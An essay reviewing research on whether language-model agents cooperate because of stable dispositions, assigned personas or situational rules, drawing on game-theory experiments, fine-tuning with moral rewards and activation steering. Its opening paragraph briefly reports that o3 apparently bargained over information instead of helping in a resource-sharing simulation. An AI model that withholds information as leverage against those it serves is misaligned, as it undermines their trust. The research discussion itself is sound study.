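In GovSim, explicit numbers account for most of the universalization prompt's benefit. This fits the second explanation, since a well-meaning agent that can't work out the safe catch needs only to be told the number. The behavior of OpenAI's o3 does not fit, because its notes in Yadav and colleagues' experiment suggest that it was bargaining over information rather than trying to help and miscalculating.

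An agent can make a wrong choice because of its forecast or because of its aims, and the choice alone does not show which. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses a design that could separate the two causes. A model plays thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a program with a fixed strategy, and the prompt names neither the game nor the strategy. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers estimate the probability the model gives to its opponent being an unconditional cooperator and the probability that the model will defect.

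A model that defects after wrongly predicting that its opponent will be hostile might have cooperated if it had predicted the opponent's behavior correctly. A wrong prediction can't explain defection when the model has correctly identified its opponent as an unconditional cooperator.

### Playing a character

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that models learn to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written a text, because this helps them predict what comes next. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposed describing a chatbot's behaviour as role play. On this view, a model given the instruction "You are selfish" plays a selfish character, and a story about friends or business rivals can also suggest a character, though less directly.

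Consistent with this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, changed one word of Llama-3.1-8B's persona instruction in the dictator game, where it had money to divide. The model gave away 49.1 per cent on average as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 per cent as a "selfish" one.

In some models in Han and colleagues' experiment, the effect of the same persona reversed when the size of the penalties changed, which does not fit this explanation.

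Models may also play some characters less well than others. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) sorts fictional characters into four moral levels, from heroes to villains, and reports that models fail to portray the villains. If so, their training limits the roles that a prompt can bring out.

Role play also does not explain what a model does when the prompt assigns no character. Without one, Llama-3.1-8B gave 46.4 per cent, close to what it gave as a generous persona and well above the human average of about 28 per cent. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), however, found that Qwen 2.5-7B behaved much the same with no character instruction as with a self-interested one. The two studies used different prompts, and *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns that slight changes of wording significantly affect choices in dictator games. But if the difference is real, it must come from the models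 themselves, since neither prompt suggested a role.

### Following a rule that depends on the situation

The similarity experiment offers a precise example of a stable rule. Kundu and colleagues describe an agent that, when considering a change of strategy, assumes its partner will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. A shared strategy is in equilibrium if no such change would raise the agent's payoff. This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, but when b is 1 the agents must choose the strategy that is best if everyone uses it.

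In that experiment's prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is stable when b is at least one half, which is also the threshold on the evidential view. Several models, including Gemini 3 Flash, behaved roughly as this rule predicts. As the score rose, they also argued more often that similar agents will choose alike, and this argument appeared in up to 96 per cent of their written reasoning.

However, Gemini also responded to random similarity scores, which a sensible version of the rule would ignore. Other models seem to lack such a rule. For example, humans cooperate less with new partners, but the small models that played with fixed and changing partners did not.

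An agent can also follow a stable rule without responding to others. Han and colleagues found that an agent's next move generally depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's. An agent would produce this pattern if it mostly repeated itself or if it followed its persona throughout the game.

### Traits and situations

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people. In *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel (1968) reviewed studies of traits such as honesty and found that people's behaviour in one situation only weakly predicted their behaviour in another, with correlations seldom much above 0.3. He concluded that broad traits explain less than psychologists had assumed, and that situations matter more.

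Seymour Epstein (1979), in *The Stability of Behavior*, replied that a single act is too unreliable a measure of a trait. He recorded people's behaviour over many days and found that averages were much more stable than single observations. A standard formula shows why. If behaviour in any two situations has a correlation of r, averages over two separate sets of n comparable situations have a correlation of

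nr/(1 + (n − 1)r).

When r is 0.3 and n is 10, this is 0.81. Both psychologists could therefore be right, because someone's average honesty may be very stable even though it is a weak predictor of whether she will cheat on a particular test.

Researchers can apply this argument to language models more easily than to people, because they can run thousands of games, each starting with no memory of the last. But the formula assumes that the situations are a fair sample and that their peculiarities cancel out. A thousand games with very small penalties would give a precise estimate of how Grok 4.20 cooperates at that scale, but using it to predict cooperation at other scales would be badly misleading.

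Han and colleagues' published rates allow a rough version of Mischel's calculation. Across their five models, the correlation between cooperation at the smallest payoff scale and cooperation at the largest was about −0.1. Without Grok, it was about 0.6. Five models are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that a trait may describe some models much better than others. Han and colleagues advise against treating measures of cooperation as fixed traits.

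There is also no obvious set of prompts to average over, because researchers can invent any number of layouts and stories. They have no natural sample like the days of a person's life. For example, averaging GPT-5.2's cooperation rates with a prose persona and a bullet list would be useful only to someone who expected to use both layouts equally often. A company could sample from the prompts its agents will receive, but it would still need to look at the worst results, because agents with a good average can still make a harmful decision.

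Mischel later took a position between the two. In 1995, he and Yuichi Shoda argued that people have stable patterns of the form "if this happens, then she does that". One child may be aggressive when other children tease him but not when adults scold him, while another shows the reverse. This view is close to the fourth explanation and to the definition of a cooperative disposition, which allows behaviour to vary with relevant features of the situation.

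The comparison with people has limits. A person's if-then pattern usually involves things that matter to her, such as who is teasing her, and researchers would hesitate to count her response to bullet points as part of her character. A model can also play many characters, so its average behavior may combine patterns that never occur together.

### Fine-tuning on the prisoner's dilemma

Changing the model can test these explanations more directly than changing only the prompt. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model, by having it play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and rewarding some of its moves. To avoid memorised answers, they did not name the game in the training prompt. They labelled the cooperative move "action1" and the selfish move "action2". The prompt also included a payoff table, both players' previous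 moves and a question about which action would score the most points.

The researchers compared four rewards:

- The selfish reward was the model's own points.
- The rule-based reward, which they call deontological, was a penalty of 3 for defecting against an opponent that had just cooperated.
- The utilitarian reward was the two players' combined points.
- The mixed reward was the model's own points minus the rule-based penalty.

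Training lasted 1,000 episodes, mostly against a tit-for-tat program, and the researchers repeated it with five random seeds. The selfish reward taught the model to defect, while the utilitarian reward taught it to cooperate. With the rule-based reward, it learned to almost never defect against a cooperator. When Tennant and colleagues trained a model with the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then switched to a moral reward, the model unlearned some of its selfishness.

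The selfish model did not learn to earn as much as it could. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 4 points once and then 1 a round, while constant cooperation earns 3 a round. One likely reason is that the training credited each move only with that round's points, which would have made the model short-sighted as well as selfish.

Tennant and colleagues next tested the models on four other games with new labels, "action3" for cooperation and "action4" for defection. The opponent played at random. The model trained with the rule-based reward mostly defected after the opponent defected but almost never after the opponent cooperated, so its behaviour still depended on the opponent's last move.

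The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even where defecting would have produced a higher combined score. In one game, the players earn 4 points each if both defect, 1 each if both cooperate and nothing if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, defecting produces a combined 4 points a round on average and cooperating produces 1. The model had therefore learned to choose the cooperative move, which happened to maximise the combined score in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the score itself.

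Other tests kept the prisoner's dilemma and changed how the prompt presented it:

| Change to the prompt | Behaviour of the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|
| Payoffs in sentences, with a friend as the partner | Very similar to behaviour with the table |
| A story about cleaning a shared flat, with no payoffs | Closer to random, but still leaning in the trained direction |
| The name "Prisoner's Dilemma", with no payoffs | Closer to random, but still leaning in the trained direction |
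| The two training labels with their meanings swapped | Models kept choosing the old labels, so the selfish model looked moral and the others looked worse |
| Both the rows and the columns of the payoff table in reverse order | The selfish model looked more cooperative than the morally trained ones |

The effect of training therefore persisted with some new wording but weakened or reversed with other changes. The successful test with "action3" and "action4" is less convincing than it seems because, as Tennant and colleagues point out, a model could match the new labels to the old ones by order, treating the lower number as the cooperative move.

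The trained behaviour appeared even when the prompt gave no payoffs and described no dilemma. When told only that they were playing a game and that their opponent had previously chosen "action3", the selfishly trained models chose "action4" more often than chance. They may have carried over a general tendency to exploit others, or just a habit of answering with the second label.

*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games are too similar to show that a moral principle generalised. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original does not help much either, because the original often failed to give a permitted answer to the structured prompt.

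A second study, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of rewards. One agent learned from purely self-interested choices, and another from choices that also gave weight to a moral term. In a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest in another who can repay her, the moral agent invested 99 per cent of the time and reciprocated 88 per cent of the time.

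The two agents differed much less in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Both agents always proposed an equal split, and they accepted offers at similar rates, 56 per cent for the self-interested agent and 49 per cent for the moral one. An agent that cared only about money should accept any offer that gives it some. Both agents' choices also sometimes conflicted with their stated beliefs, so the examples had not given either a fully consistent set of preferences.

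### Steering a model's internal activity

Researchers can also alter a model's behaviour without retraining it. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Changing those numbers while the model answers shows whether they influence its choice.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the activations behind the gap between "generous" and "selfish" personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features people can often interpret. They kept features that differed between the personas in the same direction across the original prompt and eight variations, which changed the amount of money, the wording of the task or the persona word. They then selected the 2,048 most strongly associated features, or 0.024 per cent of the total.

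To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers ran the generous prompt but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that were relatively more active on reasoning problems lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the personas. Replacing 327 features that were more active on simpler judgements lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining candidates lowered it by 0.6 points.

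Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences in the two classified groups into a steering vector, f, and added it to the model's activations, h, under a prompt with no persona:

h′ = h + αf.

A positive α pushes the activations towards the generous persona and a negative α towards the selfish one. In a trust game, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent at α = 1 and 2.8 per cent at α = −1. The same vector raised or lowered contributions in a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game. The vector hardly changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it was not simply making the model give larger numbers.

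The transfer to other games is good evidence that the model reuses some of the same representations in different social decisions. The evidence about new wording is weaker, because the researchers used the eight variations to choose the features, so they are not an independent test.

Zhang and colleagues built the vector from the difference between two assigned characters, so adding it may have much the same effect as assigning a character in words. The results are therefore as consistent with role play as with a disposition of the model's own. "Altruism" may also not be the best name for the vector, because positive steering also raised the smallest offer the model would accept in the ultimatum game. An agent concerned only with the other player's income would accept lower offers. A preference for equal shares would explain both changes.

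Sun and Zhang built an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from everyday dilemmas, such as those about charity, helping colleagues and volunteering. They recorded the model's activations while it gave altruistic and non-altruistic answers, and took the average difference between the two. Because the vector didn't come from games, its effect in games is a better test of whether it transfers to new descriptions.

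Positive steering raised the model's average gift in the dictator game from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, and made it cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. Negative steering had weaker and less consistent effects, and strong negative steering even raised some offers, so selfishness may not be the exact opposite of altruism in the model's activations. Very strong steering in either direction made the model's answers less coherent, and some switched between English and Chinese.

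The model's words and actions did not always change together. In one game, the model had previously cost another player $100 and could pay compensation. The strongest altruistic steering tripled the altruism ratings that another model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only 50%. In a trust game with a partner who had betrayed it, steering with a separate forgiveness vector made the model's answers sound more forgiving, but the model entrusted the partner with less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence cautiously and often sent only about $30.

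Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects other players to do. These changed its predictions about others more than the altruism and forgiveness vectors did, which suggests that the model represents its own conduct and other players' conduct at least partly separately. Researchers could use these vectors to revisit the framing experiments. If calling the partner a friend mainly moved the activations along the expectation vector, the frame would probably be changing the model's beliefs about the partner. Movement along the altruism vector would more likely mean a change in the character or its preferences.

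Steering is not always much better than a good prompt. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, compared the two in Llama-3.3-70B on tasks that included responding to offers in the ultimatum game. Steering often had a stronger effect than a basic persona instruction, but its advantage narrowed when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used the ultimatum game to measure altruism, but accepting a low offer also earns the responder more than rejecting it.

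These experiments show that developers can make small models more or less generous by changing their activations, but not that the models have a cooperative disposition before anyone intervenes. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and Zhang tested whether steering has the same effect when a persona is written as a list instead of prose, or when every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma is multiplied by 100.

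### Training and held-out framings

Models can learn different things from the same reward for cooperation. Under Tennant and colleagues' rule-based reward, a model that never exploits a cooperator avoids every penalty. So does a model that always answers "action1", because that label meant cooperation in every training prompt. The reward therefore cannot favour either model, and they behave differently only when something changes, such as the meaning of the label.

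The failures in that experiment follow this pattern. Tennant and colleagues varied the order in which the sentences mentioned the two labels, but in the main training runs they kept the labels' meanings and the layout of the payoff table fixed. Behaviour went wrong when they later swapped the meanings or reversed the table. If these features had varied during training, they would not have predicted the reward.

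A developer cannot vary everything, so some framings should be kept out of training and used only in tests. They need to differ in kind from the training prompts. If a model learns to conserve fish in one simulated lake, a second lake with a different name is a weak test. A better set would include a pasture, a house full of trash, a plain table of payoffs and the same instructions written as a list. Ye and colleagues' neutral, moral and risk wordings could also be used, with one of them left out of training.

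The tests should also include cases where the kind of cooperation a model was trained for is the wrong choice. The utilitarian model looked successful in the prisoner's dilemma, and its mistake showed only in a game where both players did better by defecting. A model trained to cooperate with other agents could be tested in a market where those agents propose to fix prices.

Developers would need to report results for each framing separately, since a high average can hide a framing in which cooperation disappears. They would also need new framings whenever they change the training in response to a failed test, because the old framings will have influenced the model. Even a model that passes may depend on a cue that nobody thought to vary.
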